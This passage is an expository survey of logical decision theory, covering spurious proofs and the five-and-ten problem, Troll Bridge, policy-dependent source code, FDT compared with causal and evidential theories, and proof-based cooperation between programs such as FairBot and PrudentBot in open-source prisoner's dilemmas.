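5. T would therefore have proved something false.
6. So if T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, $5 and $10 are the only figures it proves. For the same reason, T cannot prove that the agent avoids either action, so the diagonal rule never comes into play. The agent compares $5 with $10 and sends.

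The spurious proof in the original five-and-ten problem depended on stopping the agent from taking the $10. The same proof would make Slepnev's agent take the $10, so Löb's theorem can't be used to derive that proof. An agent with a sound theory never has to carry out this seemingly reckless rule.

Like the argument about Slepnev's 2010 agent, this one can be made only from outside the theory. Slepnev confirmed in the comments that T cannot prove the agent safe from other figures. He had first written that a spurious proof would make the theory inconsistent, but a reader corrected him and he changed this to "unsound", because a theory can prove a falsehood without contradicting itself.

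This remedy preserves every link that T can prove. Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, and it would act the same way if the world program were replaced with a scrambled version that T could prove equivalent. However, the agent cannot prove what it will do before it acts. It also needs, in advance, a list of its possible actions, a sound theory, an oracle that no computer could implement, and a world for which T can prove a utility for every action. Benson-Tilsen adds that the description of the world must be clear enough for T to prove simple facts easily, such as that the agent does not take two actions at once.

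Requiring an exact figure can fail when utilities are arbitrary real numbers. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* therefore has the agent look for lower bounds by proving that an action yields at least *u*. If the theory is sound, the agent gets at least the amount it has proved for the action it takes.

Nesov at first thought that the diagonal rule had solved an old problem, since it gives the agent a consistent theory of what follows from each action, including those it will not take. He soon decided that this was less interesting than it looked, because one could get the same result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that T cannot understand. But this requires finding every instance of the agent in the world, and anyone who can do that has already found what depends on the agent. The diagonal rule's advantage is that the agent makes itself opaque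 to T, so no replacement is needed.

One of Slepnev's readers tried to get the same effect with chance. Suppose that each instance of the agent has a small, independent probability of running a random algorithm instead. Every action is then possible, so the agent can calculate conditional probabilities without dividing by zero and compare them as the chance of error shrinks to zero. Slepnev objected that the errors would have to affect all the copies together. In the small problem, if the agent normally keeps its note, an instance that sends has almost certainly made an error. Because the errors are independent, its copy has probably not made one and keeps its note as usual, so sending appears to be worth about $0.

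#### Searching from the best outcome down

An agent needs no separate diagonal rule if it searches in the right order. The algorithm in *Two Attempts* starts with the best outcome and checks each action in turn for a PA proof that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action that passes. If none passes, it moves on to the next-best outcome. In the small problem, it would find no proof that either action yields $15, then find the proof that sending yields $10, and send. *From halting oracles to modal logic* gives an even shorter agent for a world that pays 10 for one action and 5 for the other. This agent searches only for a proof that an action yields 10.

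This order prevents spurious proofs from leading the agent to a worse outcome, much as picking the largest utility did for Slepnev's 2010 agent. If PA proved that the agent did not take some action, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, refuting the proof, or another that provably leads to the best outcome.

This protection extends only to the agent's own choices. *Two Attempts* applies the same algorithm to a program that always returns "Low", in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program does not return "Medium", and therefore proves that returning "Medium" would lead to 3. If the algorithm considers Medium before High, it picks Medium as the program's best action. The program does not respond to proofs about itself, so it cannot refute them. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether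 the program is an agent any more than a rock with "Low" written on it. If it is not, the error may not matter in this case, but the method still cannot determine in general what a program would have gained by returning something else.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* is a harder test of the diagonal rule. An agent wants to cross a bridge, which a troll will blow up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as an error in its logic. In the formal version, staying off the bridge is worth 0, and crossing is worth 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is inconsistent. PA is consistent as far as anyone knows, so the agent should cross.

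Suppose the agent reasons in PA and uses the diagonal rule, checking the action of crossing first. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves Q and that the agent crosses.
2. Crossing cannot have won the comparison in step 3 of the agent's algorithm, because −10 is less than 0. (If PA also proved some other figure for crossing, it would prove that the agent does not cross, and the diagonal rule would apply before any comparison.)
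3. So the agent crossed because of the diagonal rule, which means that PA proves it does not cross.
4. PA can also verify that this proof exists and that it makes the agent cross. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses, and so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. So if PA proves Q, Q is true. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves Q.
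7. The agent compares −10 with 0 and stays where it is.

Q is true only because the agent does not cross. Slepnev's proof ruled out such a result by relying on an obvious competing theorem about each action, such as "sending implies $10". Here the competing theorem would be "crossing implies 10", which PA cannot prove without proving its own consistency. Without a second payoff for crossing, PA has no contradiction from which to prove that the agent does not cross, so the diagonal rule never applies. The rule stops an agent from proving that it will not take an option, but it does not ensure that a theorem about a rejected option describes what would have happened if the agent had taken it.

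Demski objects that the agent should be at most uncertain whether crossing would destroy the bridge, but it is sure that it would. The agent also reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. A commenter replied that the result depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no useful proof. Demski answered that it would be worrying enough if an agent needed such a detail to act sensibly, and that one could adapt the troll to other agents by changing what counts as a dumb reason.

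The agent's reasoning has defenders. One reader paraphrased it roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, so I had better not cross. Demski agreed that this is not obviously pathological. An opposing principle from the same discussion is that an agent should work out where a move leads before deciding that only a mad agent would make it. Otherwise, the move may look mad only because the agent avoids it. Each step of the defence is correct for this agent, since its code gives it no sane way to cross, but it has no sane way to cross because it reasons like this. The same problem affected the agent that never turned right because only a damaged version of it would.

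*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version without the diagonal rule. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and takes action 2 otherwise. If the agent takes action 1, then PA has proved that action 1 yields 10, and PA can also verify that the agent takes action 1. So PA proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so the payoff is 0. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

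This result also counts against a test that one of Slepnev's readers proposed for telling silly conditionals from serious ones. Under the test, "if P, then Q" is silly when P has a shorter disproof, or Q a shorter proof, than the conditional has. Slepnev answered that he could defeat the test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer, but here it fails without any such change. PA neither disproves "the agent takes action 1" nor proves "the agent gets 0", so the conditional linking them counts as serious, however long its proof is. The post nevertheless argues that we should trust the intuition that getting 0 is not a real consequence of taking action 1.

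### Changing the source code along with the action

In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor doubts that a good account of counterpossibles is possible, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually leads to a contradiction. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X on those observations, yet it remembers feeling that it could have taken Y. To agree with its earlier self, it seems to need a world in which A returns Y, but no such world exists.

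One of her alternatives is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened otherwise. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what each action would imply and choose on that basis. Slepnev's agents work this way. In the small problem, the agent rates keeping at $5 and sending at $10 only until it knows which it will do, after which every conditional about the other action is vacuously true. Taylor dislikes the relativism this brings. An agent that has more computing power than another, and already knows how the other will choose, can hardly judge the other's decision. The view also leaves the agent open to spurious proofs, so it probably needs something like the diagonal rule, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem.

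Taylor came to prefer *policy-dependent source code*. No single program can implement two policies, so if the robot's policy had been to take Y on learning that its code was A, its code would have been some other program B, and it would never have seen that its code was A. On this view, the robot's question rests on the mistaken assumption that what an agent observes depends only on what it has done up to that point. The code it sees depends on its whole policy, including what it does afterwards. The supposed world contains no contradiction, and supposing it also blocks spurious proofs. Such a proof shows that code A does not take some action, but an agent that supposes it takes that action no longer supposes that its code is A. Taylor concludes that the diagonal rule is unnecessary on this view.

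In the small problem, an agent that actually keeps its note would evaluate sending by supposing that its code was B. Whether this gives the right answer depends on where the copy's code came from. If someone duplicated the agent's code, the copy would have code B too, and sending would be worth $10. If a different programmer wrote the copy's code independently, changing the agent's code does not obviously change the copy's. The agent must either know how the two programs came to agree or suppose a change to both.

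One of the two objections Demski raised in the comments was that if the code is different but its programmers worked exactly as they did, the code may contradict the way they wrote it. Taylor accepted that the supposition would have to run backwards in time. If the programmers wrote B, something earlier was different too, and so on back to different initial conditions, random events or laws of physics.

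Demski then asked whether such distant worlds would be any guide to action. Suppose an agent has repeatedly chosen between left and right, and left has always given a reward of 10. To consider going right, it must imagine being a program that goes right despite everything it has learned. The likeliest worlds containing such programs may be very unlike ours. Some may give a reward of 100 for going right, in which case the agent would go right. Demski sketched how this could keep happening, using a series of programs with built-in exceptions. The Nth program goes right if there have been at least N turns and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If about a tenth of these programs are in worlds with very high rewards, then by about N = 10 one of them gets such rewards. The agent copies it by going right, and so never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski stressed that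 he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason.

Taylor replied that counterpossible worlds are stranger, because in them a program that purely maximises some utility function goes right even though going left is plainly better by that function. It is easier, she argued, to imagine that the agent has a different utility function or is not a maximiser at all. This reply addresses only how strange the worlds are. It does not answer Demski's objection, which was that the rewards in his worlds have nothing to do with the actual choice. Taylor expected policy-dependent code to have much in common with EDT, since both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy, but she said the theory was not yet well worked out.

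Another commenter suggested a more conservative version, which supposes that the code is A′, identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. This keeps the rest of the world close to the actual one and so avoids most of Demski's distant worlds. But the troll might regard an agent with this exception in its code as crossing for a dumb reason, a possibility Taylor raised herself.

### Conditional probability without division

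Demski proposed a different repair for nonrealism, replacing the conditionals of logic with conditional probabilities. The usual definition, which divides by P(A), is still too close to logical implication to block the Troll Bridge argument. He instead takes conditional probability as basic, as the philosopher Alan Hájek has urged, so that P(B | A) can have a definite value even when P(A) is zero. An agent certain that it will keep its $5 could then still assign probability 1 to receiving $10 if it sends. Demski claims that such an agent can avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. However, the agent's ordinary probabilities do not determine these values for an action it is certain not to take, so it would need another source for them.

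*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) applies probabilistic reasoning to the related problem of whether an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent maintains them over time. Earlier work on tiling concerned agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and ran into obstacles from Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong had noted that these obstacles do not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he gave no positive result. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. These results bear on whether an agent would keep using its decision procedure, not on how that procedure should evaluate an action the agent will not take.

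## Logical dependence compared with causation and correlation

Substitution, surgery and proof search are all ways to work out what would change along with a choice, but they don't determine what kind of relation connects the choice to those changes. If the relation is only correlation, UDT and FDT are elaborate forms of EDT. If it is a kind of causation, causal theorists could accept it without giving up their principles.

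### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Suppose two calculators compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other will show 7336 too. They may have misread the display, or a cosmic ray may have struck a circuit, but if neither calculator makes a mistake, both must give the same answer. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's model of the agent are like these calculators. An imperfect model, or some randomness in the agent, weakens the dependence without removing it.

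Now suppose one calculator is in Paris, the other is in Tokyo, and both happen to be pink. Their colours match, as their answers do, but if the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Levinstein and Soares (2020) capture this contrast in *Cheating Death in Damascus* by defining all implementations of a function as having identical results even in counterfactual cases.

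This way of speaking suggests that there is an abstract object, the function, which both calculators somehow obey. Yudkowsky and Soares speak this way only to simplify their explanation, and they take no position on what kind of thing a computation is. One could also say that the two calculators depend on each other.

### Time, physical links, symmetry and ignorance

| | Causation | Correlation | Logical dependence |
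|---|---|---|---|
| **Order in time** | Causes come before effects | No order | No order |
| **Physical link** | Runs from cause to effect | None needed between the two, though they often share a cause | None needed |
| **Symmetry** | One-way | Two-way | Two-way between copies, one-way from function to copy |
| **Effect of knowing more** | None | Can remove the correlation | Removes its value as evidence |

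A function returns the same output for the same input whenever it is computed, so an agent can treat yesterday's prediction in the same way as a decision that its copy will make next week. This doesn't require a signal from the future, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an FDT agent who understands physics would deny that information travels backwards in time.

Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events, so a common cause might explain why their answers agree. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore imagine two calculators whose answers still match even though they are on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently.

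Such a match does not fit easily into a causal graph. Barnett gives two conditions that these graphs must meet. If two variables are correlated and neither affects the other, they must have a common cause. And once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. A reasoner who knows how both calculators work and which keys their users pressed, but who has not done the sum, knows all the relevant physical causes. Yet seeing 7336 on one display would still reveal what the other will show. To satisfy Barnett's conditions, the graph needs another node for the answer to 6288 + 1048, with an arrow to each display. FDT adds such a node for the output of the agent's decision function.

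Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate causation with a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever the calculator shows. Changing the display would change her note, but not vice versa. Correlation has no direction, because if A makes B more likely, B also makes A more likely. The dependence between the calculators in Paris and Tokyo is also symmetrical, since they are equally informative about each other, but their dependence on the function they both compute runs only one way. A cosmic ray that made the Paris calculator show 7436 would change neither the sum nor the display in Tokyo. Likewise, an agent whose hand slips in front of Newcomb's boxes has no influence on the prediction, because its decision function has not returned anything different.

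Ignorance of the answer matters because a reasoner who already knows it is 7336 learns nothing about one calculator by looking at the other, except perhaps that one of them is faulty. Similarly, the agent has to find Nesov's moral arguments before it can prove what it will do.

FDT, however, does not make ignorance part of the relation. Suppose an FDT agent is almost certain that it will take one box, and so is 99% certain that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it still has reason not to take both, because its decision function would then have to return something else, and the prediction would probably have been different too. They compare this with expecting elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. The dependence therefore still holds when the agent knows its own choice, but only if we can make sense of counterpossibles. Nesov's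 version avoids that requirement, but it gives the agent no information about the other action once the agent knows what it will do.

### Is causation a special case?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. They support this with the example of a scribe who writes down what a calculator displays. Her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else.

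This is true if "subjunctive dependence" covers everything that would have been different, but doubtful on their definition, which requires two systems to compute the same function. A ball and the window it breaks do not compute a function together in any obvious sense. The scribe doesn't fit well either, because her note depends on the display even when the display is wrong. If a cosmic ray makes the calculator show 7436, she writes 7436, whereas the calculator in Tokyo still follows the sum.

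It is easier to defend the weaker claim that an FDT agent, when it intervenes on its decision function, also takes account of the physical effects of its act, because FDT's graph contains causal arrows as well as logical ones. Dai's world programs connect causation and logical dependence more closely by treating physical effects as computational consequences of the algorithm's output. On that picture, the causal effects of a choice are the part of its logical consequences that runs through ordinary physics, but a causal theorist need not accept the picture.

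### A correlation that gives no influence

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compares the theories by how much of the world each one changes when it supposes a different action. EDT changes the most, because it adjusts everything correlated with the action. CDT changes the least, and FDT is somewhere in between. A case called XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised, shows why one might not want to change as much as EDT does. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.)

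An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- the house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter; or
- the house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

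The letter explains all this. There are four possibilities:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| **She would refuse** | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

An EDT agent who has received the letter pays. Given the letter, paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are, so she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. But whether there are termites does not depend on her. If the chance of termites is 10%, someone disposed to pay has an expected loss of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900, while someone disposed to refuse has an expected loss of $100,000.

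The correlation exists only among people who receive the letter. The letter is an effect of both the termites and the predicted response, so Barnett's first condition does not require a common cause for the correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge, and even if she already knows that she will pay. She is therefore not helped by a familiar defence of EDT, that an agent who knows her own motives learns nothing more from her act.

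CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose that the letter has come and the house has termites. The CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have the letter and the termites, and would be $1,000 poorer. That outcome would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks that if she had paid, the letter would never have come, though the house would still have termites. Her response makes a difference to whether she gets the letter, but not to whether the house has termites.

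This is good evidence against letting every correlation count, but the agent's mistake also depends on updating. If an EDT agent chose her policy before the letter arrived, she would use the 10% chance of termites in her calculation and refuse. Separating correlation from logical dependence in an agent that does not update requires another case. The traditional one is the smoking lesion, in which a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An FDT agent smokes because whether she has the lesion does not depend on a prediction of her decision. But Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem badly confused and recommend abandoning it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation, so the problem requires the agent to live among people who decide differently from her without knowing that they do.

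### Spohn's common cause

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a causal decision theorist can take one box in Newcomb's problem without appealing to logical dependence. He had favored taking both boxes since the 1970s, but came to think that complaining about rewards for irrationality was "self-pitying".

The usual causal graph includes the act but not the decision that leads to it. Spohn adds a node for the *decision situation*, the beliefs and desires that end in an intention to act. If the predictor responds to that situation, the situation is a common cause of the act and the prediction. Both arrows run forward in time, and the agent should decide to take one box. Deleting the decision node from the graph leaves an arrow from the act to the prediction, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow". This arrow is only a trace of the missing common cause, though it looks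 like backwards causation.

He uses three stories about smoking to explain which correlations matter.

1. Smoking causes cancer, so one should not smoke.
2. A gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so abstaining achieves nothing and one may as well smoke.
3. The desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some other route. In this case, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

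He argues that Newcomb's problem is like the third story. The philosopher Ellery Eells treated it like the second, with some unknown cause causing both the decision and the prediction. In Eells's version, an agent who knows her own decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she takes both boxes.

Spohn finds his argument most convincing in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make them feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money does not depend on drinking. By noon there is no reason to drink, so it seems impossible to sincerely intend to. According to Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so a decision before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and is worth making.

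The person in the toxin puzzle knows about the offer before the scan, but people in Newcomb's problem usually start thinking about the boxes after the prediction. Spohn therefore has to suppose that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as we already believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The earlier commitment gives the predictor something to detect, but it makes deliberation look more like a discovery than a choice. UDT does not need an earlier commitment, because the agent is settling what its algorithm returns both at the time of the prediction and at the time of the choice.

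The account also does not extend easily to an exact copy. Two copies reach their decisions separately, and neither decision causes the other. If their shared code explains why the decisions match, the common cause precedes both decisions, as it does in Eells's graph. Under Spohn's principles, the agent then has no reason to cooperate.

### Ignoring observations and counting logical dependence

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) also distinguishes a predictor from a copy in its classification. A mechanised graph pairs each variable with a second variable representing the mechanism that sets its probabilities. For a decision D, this mechanism is the agent's policy, or decision rule, written D̃. An accurate prediction depends on this rule, so the graph does not need a separate node for the agent's disposition.

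The classification has two dimensions. An *updateful* theory chooses an act and conditions on what the agent has observed, while an *updateless* theory chooses a rule and does not condition. The theories also differ in whether they condition on the choice or intervene on it. With U for utility and Obs for the observations, four of them calculate the following expected values:

EDT: E( U | D, Obs )

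CDT: E( U | do(D), Obs )

Updateless EDT: E( U | D̃ )

Updateless CDT: E( U | do(D̃) )

FDT uses the same formula as updateless CDT but applies it to a different graph. In the twin dilemma, a physical intervention on an agent's rule changes the rule that this agent's source code has produced and does not affect the twin. A logical intervention changes what the code produces wherever it occurs, so the twin's rule changes too. Updateful FDT intervenes on the act in a logical graph that has an arrow from the act to the rule.

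MacDermott and colleagues compare all six theories on three problems. In one of them, Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts the million in only if it predicts that the agent would take one box after seeing the million there.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, million visible | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
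| **CDT** | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| **Updateful FDT** | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Transparent Newcomb, an agent who sees the million gains an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who would do this average only $11,000, because they rarely see the million. Agents who would leave the thousand when they see the million, and take it otherwise, average $990,010.

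Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem whether or not it can see the million, but defects against its twin, because its rule physically causes the prediction but not the twin's rule. Updateful FDT cooperates with its twin but takes both boxes when it can see the million. So an agent can ignore its observations or count logical dependence without doing the other. UDT and FDT do both. Barnett's own proposal, policy-based causal decision theory, counts only causal dependence but sometimes does not condition on observations.

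Updateless CDT takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem because it intervenes on a rule instead of an act. Ignoring observations cannot explain why its answer differs from ordinary CDT's, since there is nothing to observe in this problem. MacDermott and colleagues think that choosing a rule while still conditioning on observations would rarely differ from choosing an act, but it does differ for a causal agent here.

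They also ask how an agent could learn the probabilities it needs. An EDT agent can watch similar agents choose, and a CDT agent could in principle assign acts to them at random. Nobody knows what experiment would reveal the effects of a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on questionable problems such as the smoking lesion. If so, a reasoner that has stopped updating can usually rely on correlations and get FDT's answers. The distinction between correlation and logical dependence would then matter more for explaining those answers than for reaching them. (Among updateful theories it matters in practice too, because updateful FDT and EDT disagree about XOR blackmail.)

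### Environments that respond to a policy

Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of agents that can form hypotheses about a world larger than themselves, suggests another way to define acausal influence. An agent's influence is causal if the environment responds only to its acts, and acausal if the environment's behaviour can depend on the agent's whole policy, including its responses to observations that never occur.

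In an intermediate *pseudocausal* type, a state of the world is a complete history of acts and observations but does not include the policy. The agent can then avoid a bad history by acting in a way that would contradict it. XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging fit this type, but transparent Newcomb does not, because the predictor responds to what the agent would do on seeing the million, and a history in which the agent sees an empty box and takes both boxes does not record that. For an ordinary Bayesian, the pseudocausal type is no different from the causal one, because any probability distribution over histories corresponds to a distribution over environments that respond only to acts.

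This definition does not mention algorithms, so it applies whether a predictor simulates the agent or just knows it well. It is therefore more general than subjunctive dependence, but it does not specify why the environment responds to the policy. Updateless CDT and FDT disagree about the twin for that reason.

### Which algorithm is a machine running?

Subjunctive dependence requires two systems to compute the same function, but MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is any objective fact about whether they do. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not, so that −7336 appears in place of 7336. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it. If the foreign convention is the opposite, the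 two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes here, and that which algorithm they run depends on how we interpret them. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation, so FDT would recommend taking one box on one interpretation and two boxes on another.

A theory of computation might rule out the unwanted interpretations. But most such theories look for a mapping from physical states to computational states, and the same process can have many mappings. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to share the structure of the agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to imagine a different economy when it supposed a different output.

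Demski answered in the comments that he needs facts about which computations are occurring for other purposes too, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. He also suggested treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, much as Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem, though he granted that more indeterminacy is still worse. He agreed that a good account must not bring in the economy, and called this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He also replied that causal theorists have a similar problem, because physics is mathematical and so physical counterfactuals are ultimately mathematical too. A robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers.

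The foreign calculator is a weaker objection to accounts based on inference. Anyone who knows how both devices work can infer −7336 on one from 7336 on the other, whatever the minus sign means. Nesov's agent needs only inferences like this and never has to decide whether two programs are the same. The economy example is also a weaker objection to such an agent if one can find the mapping only by first looking at what the economy does, since the mapping would then yield no new inferences. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, still needs a rule for which mappings count.

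MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a statistical regularity. If Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take two, a predictor who knew only the agent's nationality could do better than chance. That is enough for a Newcomb problem, even though the predictor does not represent the agent's algorithm. FDT would then seem to recommend taking two boxes, although the usual argument for one-boxing does not depend on the predictor's method. Demski was willing to accept two-boxing in some cases like this, but thought that others might involve a weak logical link. If a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children explains the agent's choice, then supposing that the agent chose differently might mean supposing that those readers did too, though that might not be enough to change the prediction.

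In another example, a physical condition makes people tend to take one box and also, by a separate route, puts money in the box. This looks like mere correlation, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the second route instead runs through an observer who examines the condition, predicts the agent's choice and fills the box accordingly, FDT would presumably recommend taking one. But the observer can be made gradually simpler until it is just another link in the causal chain, and at some point the recommendation must change back. Demski replied that under any theory of expected utility, a tiny change can sometimes reverse the choice. Ordinarily, though, one option's expected utility gradually overtakes the other's, whereas here the agent would go from ignoring the correlation to counting all of it. FDT can avoid the jump if dependence comes in degrees, as it does for an opponent who matches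 the agent 80% of the time. Nobody has yet explained how to measure how much a crude observer's guess depends on the agent's reasoning.

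## Influence through other agents' reasoning

A copy runs the agent's own algorithm, but even a crude observer can infer something about what the agent will do. A choice can therefore influence someone who is neither a copy of the agent nor in contact with it, if that person infers something that depends on the choice and acts on it. Games between computer programs are the best place to start, because we can state exactly what each program infers about the other.

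### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and returns an action. In the prisoner's dilemma used in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where the players are language models, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by changing only its own program.

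A program that always defects is in equilibrium with itself, and so is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots with identical code get 3 each. But Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that two CliqueBots that differ only in how they encode formulas as numbers would defect against each other. Simulating the opponent doesn't solve this problem, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

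Barasz and colleagues instead use a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

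Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first showed. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so □A → B. For the same reason, □B → A.
2. Suppose PA proves "A and B". It then proves A and it proves B.
3. By step 1, both programs cooperate, so "A and B" is true.
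4. PA can carry out this reasoning from the two programs' code, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Löb's theorem also produced the spurious proof that made an agent take $5 instead of $10. Here it helps, because each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates. The opposite design, CupodBot, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two CupodBots defect against each other.

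Two FairBots are also in equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives step by step. A player who replaces FairBot with a program that defects against the other FairBot gets 1 instead of 3, because there is no proof that the new program cooperates. A replacement that cooperates gets at most 3.

#### Cooperation without a shared algorithm

The proof doesn't require the two programs to be alike. FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, even if they search for proofs in different formal theories, provided that those theories have enough in common.

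The programs don't have to compute the same function either. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this second proof in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom when it meets another PrudentBot. Proving that the other PrudentBot defects against a program that always defects requires proving that PA has no proof that this program cooperates, and PA cannot prove this.

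PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against the unconditional cooperator, while FairBot cooperates with it. Despite this difference, FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other because of what each can prove. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence as two systems computing the same function, which does not cover this case, but Nesov's account covers it because it depends only on what one can infer from a choice.

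The person who chooses which program to submit influences the other player causally, since the players hand over their code. A causal decision theorist would therefore have good reason to submit FairBot against an opponent known to have submitted it too. But once the players have exchanged code, neither program's action causes the other's. Each program acts on a proof about an action that the other may not have taken yet, which is why Barasz and colleagues compare the game to Newcomb's problem.

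#### Limits on proof and on information

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a FairBot that checks proofs only up to some length *k*. Two such programs defect if *k* is too small for any useful proof, but they cooperate once *k* is large enough, although one might expect each to search in vain until it reaches its limit. Their cooperation follows from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for proofs of limited length.

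In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since stated this theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They call the length-limited FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also settled the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot when their searches are limited, which had been an open problem. The case without limits is easier and follows from Gödel's theorem. To cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove that PA contains no proof that DupocBot defects. PA cannot prove that it lacks a proof of anything, so DupocBot defects. CupodBot, for a similar reason, cannot prove that DupocBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0.

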